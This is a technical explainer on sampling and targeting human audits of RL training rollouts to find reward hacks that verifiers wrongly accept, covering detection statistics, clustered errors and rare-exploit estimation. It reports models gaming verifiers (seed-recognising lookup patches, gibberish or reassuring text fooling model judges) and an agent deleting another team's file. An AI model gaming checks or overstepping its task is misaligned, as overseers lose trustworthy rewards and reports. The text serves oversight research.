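# Sampling and targeting human spot audits to detect rare verifier failures

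## What a spot audit of a verifier is and why it is needed

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check marks each attempt as right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the attempts that passed more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics, where the check compares a final answer with a known solution, and for programming, where the check runs the model's code against tests. Some wrong attempts pass the check, so in a spot audit people review a small part of the passing attempts to find the wrong ones.

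One programming task shows how a verifier can accept a wrong answer. A problem in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, asks for a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) prints a ChatGPT solution that is correct until its last line, which turns the sorted list into a set. Python sets don't preserve order, but small numbers often come out in ascending order anyway, and the program returns the right lists on HumanEval's test inputs. Given [6, 8, 1] as both lists, it returns the three numbers unsorted. HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per problem on average. When Liu and colleagues generated about 80 times as many, the measured success rates of 26 models dropped by up to 19% to 29%, depending on how many tries each model got.

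If a developer trained a model on this problem with the original tests, the faulty program would earn the same reward as a correct one, and the model would learn to write more programs like the faulty one.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the model at a task, including its reasoning, actions and final answer. The *verifier* is the automatic check that sets the reward, such as a test suite, an answer matcher or another model acting as judge. A *hack* is a rollout that the verifier accepts even though the rollout fails the intended task. A hack doesn't have to involve cheating. ChatGPT's set conversion looks like an honest mistake. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports less innocent cases in data that developers had used to train a coding agent, including a patch that recognises the test suite's random seeds and returns answers from a table.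 Both kinds earn the same reward, so both count as hacks. The *hack share* is the fraction of accepted rollouts that are hacks, and a *spot audit* is human review of a chosen part of the accepted rollouts to decide which ones are hacks.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can reject a correct answer as well as accept a wrong one. A spot audit of accepted rollouts will never find a wrongly rejected answer, because it excludes rejected rollouts. The two errors need separate treatment, and they tend to come from different kinds of verifier.

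In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both errors on mathematics problems. They first tested three popular rule-based verifiers, which use hand-written rules to compare the model's answer with the reference solution. More than 99% of the answers these verifiers accepted were correct. But the rules also rejected about 14% of correct answers, usually because the model had written the answer in a different form, such as 180 minutes for 3 hours. The share of accepted answers that are correct (the verifier's precision) is one minus the hack share, so a precision just over 99% still allows a hack share of nearly 1%. These were also short answers, from datasets whose makers had mostly selected for answers that are easy to check.

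A model-based verifier, in which a language model reads the answer and the solution, can accept correct answers written in a different form. On one dataset, it raised the proportion of correct answers accepted from 84% to 92%. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model for checking. On a fixed set of test cases, it had higher precision than the untuned version and recognised a larger share of correct answers. They used it in training to recheck answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected. After about 450 iterations the reward surged, but GPT-4o's regrading of answers to 1,000 sampled problems at each checkpoint showed no such improvement. The model in training had learned to exploit the verifier with answers it would wrongly accept, such as a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish.

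The fine-tuning made the verifier worse in at least one respect. When the researchers put reassuring phrases in front of wrong answers, the tuned verifier accepted 35% of them, compared with 21.7% for the untuned one. Not all verifiers have this weakness. Two from another group, which give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% on each of six main types of attack. Still, precision measured before training applies only to the answers the model gave then. The share of hacks can grow as the model changes, so estimating it requires rollouts from the current run.

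Test suites have a version of this problem that is harder to notice. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a suite which accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. The error therefore does not average out over many attempts, and running the same tests again will not expose it.

### Why the verifier's own feedback is not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method is guaranteed to detect hacks from the training log alone, whether from suspicious jumps in reward, odd patterns in the gradients or anything else in it. They write R(x, y) for the verifier's verdict on response y to prompt x, and c(x, y) for whether the response is truly correct. Each is 1 or 0, and a hack is a case with R = 1 and c = 0. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, and they call an assignment of correctness compatible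 if it respects that assumption. A compatible assignment must mark every rejected response as wrong, but it can mark an accepted response as right or wrong.

Suppose that in one world all 100,000 rollouts the verifier accepted in a week are correct, and in another 500 of them are hacks. Training in both worlds starts from the same model and uses the same random choices. The first prompt is the same, so the model gives the same response. The verifier returns the same verdict because it computes R and has no access to c, so the training algorithm makes the same update. The second step then begins from identical models, and by induction the two logs agree at every step, including all parameters and gradients. A monitor that works only from the log must therefore behave the same way in both worlds, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses 500 hacks in the second. Randomizing the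 monitor doesn't help, because its detection rate in the second world equals its false-alarm rate in the first (Proposition 4.1).

Even if hacks are guaranteed to exist, the log doesn't show which rollouts are hacks. For any compatible assignment c₁ that contains both correct responses and hacks, swapping the two groups gives another assignment, c₂ = R − c₁, that also contains hacks and produces the same log. Any label the monitor gives an accepted response is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, so the monitor's error probabilities under the two assignments add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more (Proposition 4.2).

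The same swap also prevents a controller from using the log to steer training. The controller would have to make hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely, but in the mirror world the hacks are the correct responses, so the update that helps in one world does harm in the other (Proposition 4.3). Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier does not solve this problem.

The proofs hold, but the set of worlds they allow is very large. It includes a world in which ChatGPT's unsorted list is the right answer and a sorted list is wrong. The log contains the wording of the task and the text of the program, and anyone who knows what "sorted" means can throw that world out. Moya and colleagues say as much themselves: knowledge of what a task requires can exclude the assignments on which their proofs rely, and the impossibility then no longer applies. So the result shows that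 a detector needs information about correctness from somewhere other than the verifier. It doesn't show that the information has to come from a person. (The assumption about false rejections, which real verifiers plainly violate, matters less. Dropping it only adds more compatible worlds, and the indistinguishable pairs are still among them.)

### What a human reviewer adds

A cheaper source of outside knowledge is a second language model that reads the accepted rollouts, but how well this works seems to depend on which model made the mistakes. Zhang had models judge code without running it and scored them by the chance that they rated a randomly chosen wrong program as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is guessing. On programs by small models of about a billion parameters, GPT-5.6 scored 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.89. On programs by two far stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro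 and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, those same two models scored only 0.59 to 0.64, both on their own programs and on each other's. Zhang calls this result exploratory, and it covers one benchmark. If the result holds more widely, a second model is least useful for checking rollouts from the strongest models, which are the ones developers would most want it to check.

Sometimes the reader of a transcript lacks the relevant facts. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model was given the task description, the agent's trajectory and the outcome, and was asked whether the agent had hacked the reward. It was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than chance, and by majority vote over three tries it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. It had no records of what happened on the host machine or how the reward was produced. A person given the same material would lack the same records, so an audit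 should give its reviewers the verifier's code and the environment's records along with the transcript.

Agreement between two models is also limited evidence that they are right. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* (2026) agreed on 93.6% of runs. In 23 cases where they agreed and a person had also given a clear label, the person agreed with them 18 times. In the other five, both models made the same mistake. The judges' general accuracy is probably higher than this, because the researchers picked mostly difficult cases for human labelling.

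Running a patch gives stronger evidence than reading it. Rajan took patches that had passed their tests and ran each one beside the reference fix on the same inputs. Of 873 patches, 169 gave a different result on a case that the task description covers. Not every difference is an error, so someone has to decide which ones matter. One model judged 60 of the 169 to be wrong fixes, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged another 32 to be wrong. No person labelled any of these cases, so the results are not evidence for or against human reviewers.

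Zhang's experiment again best illustrates what a person contributes. During training, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. Under written rules that a human adjudicator had signed off task by task, only 1,342 of them, or 48%, were wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the larger test set. For example, one task was to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string, and the stored answer for "Aaa" was 0 when it should have been 1. A reviewer who understands the task's purpose can overrule both sets of tests. People who know a project also apply standards that no test encodes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Maintainers consider more than correctness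 when deciding whether to merge a patch, so this rejection rate is not the share of patches that were hacks.

Nobody in this literature has shown that people recognise hacks by strong models more reliably than the best available models do. Three software engineers who checked trajectories for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That is good consistency, but reviewers who agree can all be wrong, just as models can. The case for human review is more modest. People's errors are likely to differ from those of models, which is why Zhang recommends mixing human and model review, and people decide what the task was meant to achieve.

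### A week of training as an example

In this invented example, the verifier accepts 100,000 rollouts in one week, and 500 of them (0.5%) are hacks. The team running the training doesn't know how many hacks there are or which rollouts contain them, and it can review only 600 rollouts. It also has a warning signal, perhaps a second model's suspicion score, that flags 5,000 of the rollouts. The flagged group contains 300 hacks (6%), and the remaining 95,000 rollouts contain the other 200 (about 0.2%). For simplicity, every reviewer's verdict is correct.

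At ten minutes a review, 600 reviews take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person. Reviewing everything from a single week of training would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Ten minutes is a reasonable guess because the human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) needed 8 to 12 minutes to check each agent trajectory from industrial workflows for hallucinations. Reviewing a long coding session could easily take longer.

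A hack share of 0.5% is low compared with public coding data. Rajan puts the share of wrong fixes among test-approved patches at 6.9% in the SWE-smith training set, 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. The first two figures exclude patches identical to the reference fix, which raises them slightly. The example is closer to a good rule-based verifier in mathematics, and it is harder to audit because only one in every 200 accepted rollouts is a hack.

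### Finding, estimating and correcting

How the team should use its 600 reviews depends on its goal. If it wants to find a hack so that engineers can repair the verifier, one clear example may be enough. During the training experiments in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its outputs with strings of increasingly complex code, which led the judging model to accept failed attempts. After the developers noticed this, they added a general style check, and the trick stopped working. For this purpose, the team should look where hacks are most common. Reviewing 600 flagged rollouts would find 36 hacks on average, compared with 3 in 600 rollouts picked at random.

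Estimating the hack share is a different task. The team may need this number to decide whether a rising reward reflects real improvement, or whether this week's verifier is better than last week's. Finding 36 hacks in 600 reviewed rollouts would suggest a share of 6%, twelve times the true one. To estimate the share for the whole week, the team has to know how likely each rollout was to be reviewed.

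An audit can also supply labels for correcting training. Moya and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this correction can make the model less likely to produce hacks and more likely to produce correct answers. The labels need to cover the kinds of hack the model is actually producing, including any that the warning signal misses, because even many examples of one kind may do little to reduce another.

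In the terms of their proof, a review rules out only the worlds that disagree with it about that one rollout. Logically, 600 reviews rule out nothing about the correctness of the other 99,400 rollouts. Any conclusion about those has to come from knowledge of the tasks or from how the team chose the 600.

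## How many random reviews it takes to find a rare failure

The simplest way to choose the 600 rollouts is at random, which gives every accepted rollout the same chance of review. Reviewers then don't need a theory about where the hacks are, and they can calculate the chance of finding one with a short formula. But the choice has to be truly random, because the first 600 rollouts of the week all come from the earliest version of the model, and the top of a log file may hold only one kind of task.

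### Detection probability and the rule of three

If p is the hack share, a randomly chosen rollout is correct with probability 1 − p, and n independent choices are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The audit's *detection probability*, the chance that it finds at least one hack, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the example, p is 0.5% and n is 600, so the chance of drawing only correct rollouts is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and the detection probability is 95.1%.

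To plan an audit, the team can solve the formula for n. A detection probability of C requires n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For 95%, the numerator is ln 0.05, or almost exactly −3, and for small p the denominator is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

| Hack share | Reviews for 90% | Reviews for 95% | Reviews for 99% | Hours for 95%, at ten minutes each |
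|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 5,000 |

The example's budget of 600 reviews is just enough to detect a hack share of 0.5%. For a share of 0.01%, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work. The formula doesn't depend on the number of rollouts produced that week, so 600 random reviews give nearly the same assurance about ten million rollouts as about 100,000. More reviews are needed if the rollouts are related, such as several attempts at one task, or if reviewers miss some hacks.

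Medical researchers plan safety trials the same way. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin*, a trial of a bronchitis treatment, used this formula to calculate that 48.4 patients were needed to be 95% confident of seeing at least one case of a side effect expected in 6% of patients.

### Small batches

The formula treats each draw as if the earlier ones had not changed the batch. In a small batch they do change it, because every correct rollout that a reviewer removes leaves a higher proportion of hacks among the rest. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If a batch of N rollouts contains K hacks, the chance that n reviews miss all of them is

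C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose a developer adds a new set of tasks and wants to check its first 200 accepted rollouts, one of which is a hack. The hack share is again 0.5%, so the earlier formula gives 598 reviews, which is more than the batch contains. With a single hack, the expression above for the chance of missing it reduces to 1 − n/200. The hack is equally likely to be anywhere in the batch, so a 95% chance of finding it requires reviewing 95% of the batch, or 190 rollouts. If the batch contained two hacks, 155 reviews would be enough.

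If 0.5% of rollouts are hacks, the required sample is 450 reviews in a batch of 1,000, about 580 in a batch of 10,000 and about 596 in the example's 100,000. The correction hardly matters for the example, but it matters more at very low shares, where the sample has to be a large part of the batch. If only ten of the 100,000 rollouts were hacks, about 25,900 reviews would be enough, compared with the table's 29,956.

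A clean result is also stronger evidence that a batch has no failures when the reviews cover most of the batch. *Missing data as data* gives the example that if 99% of a city's people report no burglaries, that is better evidence that there were none than the same report from 10%. Even so, if reviewers read 190 of 200 rollouts and find no failures, the ten unread rollouts could still contain one.

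### What "none found" supports

Suppose the team reviews 600 random rollouts and finds no hacks, which in the example would happen about one week in twenty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact upper limit on the hack rate after a clean sample. The limit is the rate at which a clean sample of n would have probability α, which is 1 − α^(1/n). With α at 0.05 and n at 600, the limit is 0.498%, and the rule of three gives 3/600, or 0.5%.

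The exact formula is more useful than the shortcut for small samples. Carter and Woolson give the example of a treatment meant to prevent the hearing loss that the cancer drug cisplatin causes in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take the treatment and none loses hearing, the exact 90% upper limit is 28%, just low enough to suggest an improvement. The shortcut, 2.3/7, gives 33%, which is too high to suggest one.

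If at least 0.5% of the week's accepted rollouts were hacks, a random audit of this size would have at most about a 5% chance of finding none. That 5% is a frequentist error rate over many such audits, not the probability that this week's hack share is above 0.5% given that the audit was clean.

The true hack share may be well below the limit. If it were 0.1%, the week would contain 100 hacks, and 600 reviews would miss all of them 55% of the time. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance for drugs uses the limit, 3/n, as the estimated frequency of some side effects that appeared only after a drug was on the market. This can make a side effect that no trial participant had look more common than it is.

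A Bayesian analysis does give a probability that the share is below 0.5%, but it needs a prior, a statement of what the team believed before the audit. With a prior that treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 600 clean reviews give a 95.1% probability that the share is below 0.5%, and an expected share of 1/602, or 0.17%. The close match with the frequentist figure depends on that prior. Few engineers would hold it, since it implies a 50% chance that most accepted rollouts are hacks.

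A more realistic team might suspect a specific fault. For example, it might think the verifier either has a leak that produces a hack share of 0.5% or has no hacks at all. If the team gave the leak a 50% chance before the audit, the clean result lowers this to 4.7%. If it gave the leak a 90% chance, the probability is still 31% after the audit, or 0.9 × 0.049 / (0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1). Rajan's hack shares of 2.3% to 6.9% in public coding data are a reason to start out pessimistic about an untested suite.

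Both calculations are only as reliable as the reviews behind them. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was, and how many patients it covered and for how long. For a spot audit, the first question is whether the reviewers could have recognised a hack from what they were given to read. The second includes which model the audit covered, because a week in which reviewers find no hacks is evidence only about that week's model.

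### Plans that tolerate a failure

Engineers worked out much of the theory for a similar problem, inspecting parts that factories buy by the thousand. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a method of sampling inspection in 1929. In the basic version of acceptance sampling, as it became known, an inspector draws n items at random from a delivery, called a lot, and passes the lot if at most c are defective. For a verifier, the lot could be one week's accepted rollouts.

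The *operating characteristic curve* of such a plan shows the probability that a lot passes at each defect rate. The table gives points on the curves of two plans. A lot with a hack share of 0.5% passes only 5% of the time under either plan.

| True hack share | Passes with 598 reviews, no hacks allowed | Passes with 947 reviews, one hack allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 0.05% | 74% | 92% |
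| 0.1% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.2% | 30% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Two points on the curve define a plan. The *rejectable quality level* is a defect rate that the buyer wants to catch, here 0.5%, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance that a lot with that rate passes anyway. The *acceptable quality level* is a defect rate that the buyer can tolerate, and the *producer's risk* is the chance that a lot with that rate fails. MIL-STD-105, an American military standard, indexed its plans by the acceptable quality level, and the international standard ISO 2859-1 still does.

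If the team regards a hack share of 0.1% as acceptable, a fifth of the limit, the plan that allows no hacks has a 45% chance of failing a verifier that good (the producer's risk). Allowing one hack lowers this risk to 24% but takes 947 reviews. To get both risks down to 5% or less, the team would need about 1,830 reviews, three times its budget, and would allow four hacks. These figures hold for a single audit of fixed size. A team that keeps checking the results and stops when they look good has a higher risk of passing a bad verifier.

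How much the producer's risk matters depends on what the team does after a failure. Throwing away a week of training because of one hack in 598 reviews would often be a mistake. Fixing the flaw that the hack exploited is worthwhile whatever the overall rate, so the plan with fewer reviews is fine for that purpose.

Financial auditors use discovery sampling for this second purpose. They apply it when even one case would be serious, such as a forged invoice, and they choose a sample large enough that at least one case is likely to turn up if the rate reaches a stated level. This is the same as the plan with c = 0. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of invoices lack proper approval needs a sample of 59 invoices, all properly approved, which is about a tenth of what the team needs for a hack share of 0.5%.

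When a sample turns up a deviation, International Standard on Auditing 530, which covers audit sampling, requires the auditor to investigate its nature and cause. The auditor may treat the deviation as an anomaly, unrepresentative of the other items, only in extremely rare circumstances and only after further work has made this highly certain. Engineers who find one strange hack in a random sample would do well to follow the same rule before dismissing the hack as a fluke.

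### An interval for a very low measured rate

When an audit finds hacks, the plausible range for the hack rate has a lower end as well as an upper one. A common choice is the exact 95% interval. Its lower end is the rate at which an audit of the same size would find at least as many hacks 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would find as many or fewer 2.5% of the time. In the example, 600 random reviews find three hacks on average, which gives an interval from about 0.1% to 1.5%. A budget large enough to find a hack therefore gives only a rough idea of how many there are.

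Published benchmark scores can rest on even fewer cases. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a reward-hacking rate of 0.8%. This is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each variant of a scenario ran five times. If every scenario had one variant, there were 125 runs, and the agent cheated in one.

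Astra's sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, has a rate of 1.1%, so the scores can't come from 125 equally weighted runs, because no score between 0.8% and 1.6% would then be possible. Some scenarios probably have several variants and therefore more runs, so Astra's 0.8% could be one cheating run out of five in one scenario, or three out of fifteen.

One case in 125 runs gives an exact confidence interval of 0.02% to 4.4%. Three cases in 375 runs would give about 0.2% to 2.3%, but only if the runs were independent, which is doubtful if all three cases came from the same scenario. To support a claim that the true rate is below 0.8%, OpenAI's model would have to complete 373 independent runs without cheating.

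Differences between the best models are equally uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a reported interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If that score also came from about 125 runs, Opus cheated in roughly five of them, compared with one for Astra. Two models with the same true cheating rate would split six cases at least that unevenly about one time in five. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, and no reasonable interval would bring that near the other two scores.

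Gray Swan's figure is also not a hack share, because it counts all runs, not just those that a verifier accepted, and its definition of cheating includes crossing boundaries. For example, Faisal describes an agent that was told to free up space in a shared build cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

### When one rate hides ten exploits

In the calculations so far, an audit succeeds if it finds any hack. But a team that wants to repair its verifier needs to find every *exploit*, meaning each distinct way wrong answers get past the check. Training will keep rewarding any exploit that isn't repaired.

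Suppose the 500 hacks in the example come from ten exploits, each responsible for 50 rollouts, or 0.05% of the total. The 600 reviews still have a 95% chance of finding some hack. But they have only a 26% chance of finding any particular exploit, and on average they turn up 2.6 of the ten. A 95% chance of finding one particular exploit takes 5,990 reviews by the simple formula. A 95% chance of finding all ten takes about 10,550, because the audit has to succeed ten times over. (Since these samples are a noticeable part of the 100,000 rollouts, the exact numbers are slightly lower, about 5,800 and 10,000.)

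Finding every exploit takes more reviews when some account for far fewer hacks than others. If one exploit accounts for 400 of the hacks and nine others split the remaining 100 equally, 600 reviews have a 91% chance of finding the most common exploit and about a 6% chance of finding any particular one of the others. Raising that 6% to 95% would take about 27,000 reviews by the simple formula. An audit that keeps finding the same exploit can therefore estimate the share of hacks well while missing most of the verifier's faults.

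Reviewers can use the reviews they have already done to estimate how much they are missing. If they have seen N₁ different exploits exactly once in n random reviews, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next random rollout contains an exploit they have not yet seen is N₁/n. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

To see why, imagine setting aside each of the n reviews in turn and checking whether it found an exploit that appears in none of the other n − 1. This happens for N₁ of the n reviews, so N₁/n is an estimate of the chance that the next review will find a new exploit. Correct rollouts don't count toward N₁, because they form a single group that the reviewers have seen many times.

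If the team finds three hacks in 600 reviews and each is a different exploit, the estimated combined rate of undiscovered exploits is 3/600, or 0.5%, the same as the observed hack rate. If the true hack rate were 0.5%, split equally among ten exploits, the seven unseen ones would total 0.35%. If two of the three hacks had been the same exploit, N₁ would be 1 and the estimate 0.17%. If all three had been the same, the estimate would be zero, but that wouldn't show that no other exploits exist. Three hacks in 600 would still put a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 1.3% on the total hack rate, including unseen exploits.

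The estimate also depends on how reviewers distinguish exploits. One reviewer may count all programs with memorised test answers as one exploit, while another separates those that recognise random seeds from those that recognise inputs. The second reviewer will have more exploits seen only once, and so a higher estimate of what the reviews have missed. It makes sense to group exploits by the repair the verifier needs, so that each new exploit means new work.

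### Rates too low to audit for

For a hack share of 0.001%, the rule of three requires 300,000 reviews, three times the number of rollouts in the example's week. Such rates can still matter, because a training run may produce millions of rollouts and reward every hack among them. The AI research group EleutherAI looked for a way to estimate such low rates without waiting for hacks to appear. If the rate were so low that a whole run would probably contain no hacks, the developer could conclude that the run was very unlikely to teach the model to hack.

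The researchers used *importance sampling*, which draws from a distribution in which the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference. They assumed that a reasoning model usually thinks about an exploit before carrying it out, so they gave the model the opening words of reasoning that led toward an exploit, let it finish, and recorded whether the result was an exploit. They weighted each exploit by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model would write the opening y by itself and q(y) is the probability that the source of the openings would. If an opening has a probability of one in a million under the model and one in a hundred under the source, an exploit that follows it counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

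The method works best with openings that the model might plausibly write and that often lead to exploits. To get them, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with the reasoning left out, then had the copy reason before answering. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from this copy had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the original model, or about one in seven million, and 4.1% of them led to exploits. Openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request averaged −28.8, or about one in three trillion, and 0.5% of them led to exploits.

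The test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on programming problems whose checks had deliberate flaws. A second, secure check identified which accepted programs were wrong. Because both checks were automatic, the researchers could measure the true rate by running the model many times without a prepared opening, then compare it with the estimates.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
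|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Through checkpoint 15, the estimates were between 60 and about 100,000 times too low. They came close to the true values only when exploits were so common that a small random sample would have found them. Even then, the estimates were unstable, and the one at checkpoint 76 was 140%, which is impossible for a probability.

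Importance sampling is correct on average as long as the source can produce every opening that the model can, but the source may almost never produce the openings that matter most. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind unprompted exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 at checkpoint 44. Most early exploits seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning produced a program that happened to get past the flawed check. The prepared openings were all about deliberate exploitation, so the estimate left out the most common route to an exploit.

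Four of the more complicated types of exploit did not occur in the unprompted runs before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, their estimated rate was 0.081%, close to the measured 0.099%. For the first checkpoint, the estimate was below one in 500 billion. Nothing can confirm that estimate, because the four types covered 62 problems with 64 attempts each, and about 4,000 attempts without an exploit show only that the rate was below roughly 0.08%.

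The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. EleutherAI tried to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10% from the slope of the estimates over the first few checkpoints. By the second cutoff, the slopes perfectly separated the six types that did from the ten cases that didn't. However, eight of those ten cases came from models trained on other data, which made them easy to tell apart. The model also learned by imitating examples rather than through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trend would give a warning in a real run. Because the copy has to learn from examples of the exploit, the method also can't estimate the rate of an exploit that nobody has thought of.

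## Related rollouts and fallible auditors

The calculation behind the 600 reviews assumes that every review adds new information and every verdict is correct. But eight attempts at one task often contain the same mistake, so the eighth review may add little to the first. Reviewers also miss some hacks and sometimes report hacks where there are none.

### Why attempts at one task fail together

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each prompt several times, often eight, and each answer's reward depends on how its score compares with the group's average. The answers in a group all come from the same model and go through the same tests. If the tests miss a mistake that the model tends to make on that task, several answers may pass despite containing it.

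The *intraclass correlation*, r, measures how much the members of a group resemble one another. If the overall hack share is p and one rollout in a group is a hack, each of the others is a hack with probability p + r(1 − p). This probability rises from p at r = 0 to 1 at r = 1, where every group consists entirely of hacks or has none. With p at 0.5% and r at 0.53, finding one hack raises the probability for each of the others from 0.5% to about 53%.

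Suppose reviewers read m rollouts from one group and count the hacks. If each rollout adds a variance of v to the count, m independent rollouts add mv. A correlation of r between rollouts adds another rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes mv[1 + (m − 1)r]. The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of reviews by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent reviews that would provide as much information.

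### Xin's measurement

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, estimated r for the errors of rule-based math verifiers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, answered problems from three public datasets (GSM8K, MATH and DeepMath-103K) eight times each, which gave 24,998 complete groups. Four verifiers compared the answers with the reference solutions. The strictest required an identical string, and the most lenient also accepted equivalent fractions and percentages, as well as lists in a different order.

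The estimate uses the formula

r = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1) MS_W),

where k is the group size, MS_B measures how much the error rate varies between groups, and MS_W measures how much errors vary inside them. The result was 0.530, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.500 to 0.560. The design effect for a group of eight is then 4.71, so eight rollouts carry the information of 1.70 independent ones. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a correlation of 0.657, which lowers the 1.70 to 1.43. Xin calls that comparison exploratory, because it covers only 6,500 groups and the larger model ran at reduced numerical precision.

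The correlation depended heavily on the form of the answer. It was about zero for answers with units written as text, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

Xin doesn't divide the errors into false acceptances and false rejections, but most of them were probably false rejections. A verifier that requires an identical string can hardly accept a wrong answer unless the reference solution is wrong too. The rule-based verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested also made far more false rejections than false acceptances. The answer categories come from an earlier audit in which Xin rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms and counted the rejections, a method that cannot find false acceptances.

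It is also unclear how well the figure isolates verifier errors of any kind. Human annotators labelled 5,556 of the roughly 200,000 answers, but Xin computed the correlation without those labels, from the verifiers' verdicts against the reference solutions. The paper does not explain how the verdicts alone separate a verifier's mistake from the model's. Part of the correlation may arise because some prompts are harder than others. Whether hacks cluster because of a shared mistake or a hard prompt, an auditor gains less information from reading more of the same group.

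So 0.53 does not measure how hacks cluster. The best evidence on that comes from Rajan, who checked 1,344 passing patches on DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks. Twelve were wrong, all from the same eight tasks. New tests for those tasks rejected 31 (7%) of the 437 passing patches that all the models on the leaderboard had submitted for them. If 7% is the chance that a second patch for a task is wrong when the first one is, r is only about 0.06. But those patches came from many models, and eight attempts by one model would probably be more alike. The new tests also check for specific faults and may miss others. A team that knows nothing about its own hacks could treat 0.06 as a low guess and 0.53 as a high one.

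### Seventy-five whole groups or 600 separate rollouts

With 600 reviews, the team could read all eight rollouts in each of 75 groups, or one rollout from each of 600 groups. The table shows how useful reviewing the 75 groups is if the verifier accepted every rollout in them and the hack share is 0.5%.

| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Standard error of the estimated hack share | Minimum detection probability |
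|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.29 points | 95% |
| 0.06 | 423 | 0.34 points | 88% |
| 0.53 | 127 | 0.62 points | 47% |
| 1 | 75 | 0.81 points | 31% |

The last column is a minimum because r does not fully determine how many groups contain a hack. That number is smallest when every affected group has the same number of hacks. If the counts vary, more groups contain a hack, so the audit is more likely to find one. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for clustered counts, the detection probability at r = 0.53 is 62%.

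Reading one rollout from each of 600 groups keeps the detection probability at 95% whatever the correlation. The simplest way to get nearly the same result is to ignore the groups and draw 600 rollouts at random from the 100,000, because only about a dozen pairs would share a group. If some groups have fewer accepted rollouts than others, choosing groups first and then one rollout from each makes a group's only accepted rollout more likely to be audited than any single rollout in a group with eight.

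Reviewing whole groups saves time because the reviewer has to understand the task only once. At r = 0.53, reading two rollouts per group is worthwhile only if understanding the task takes more than about 2.3 times as long as reading one rollout. At r = 0.06, the threshold is only about an eighth as long. Some methods of correcting training also need labels for whole groups, however statistically inefficient that is.

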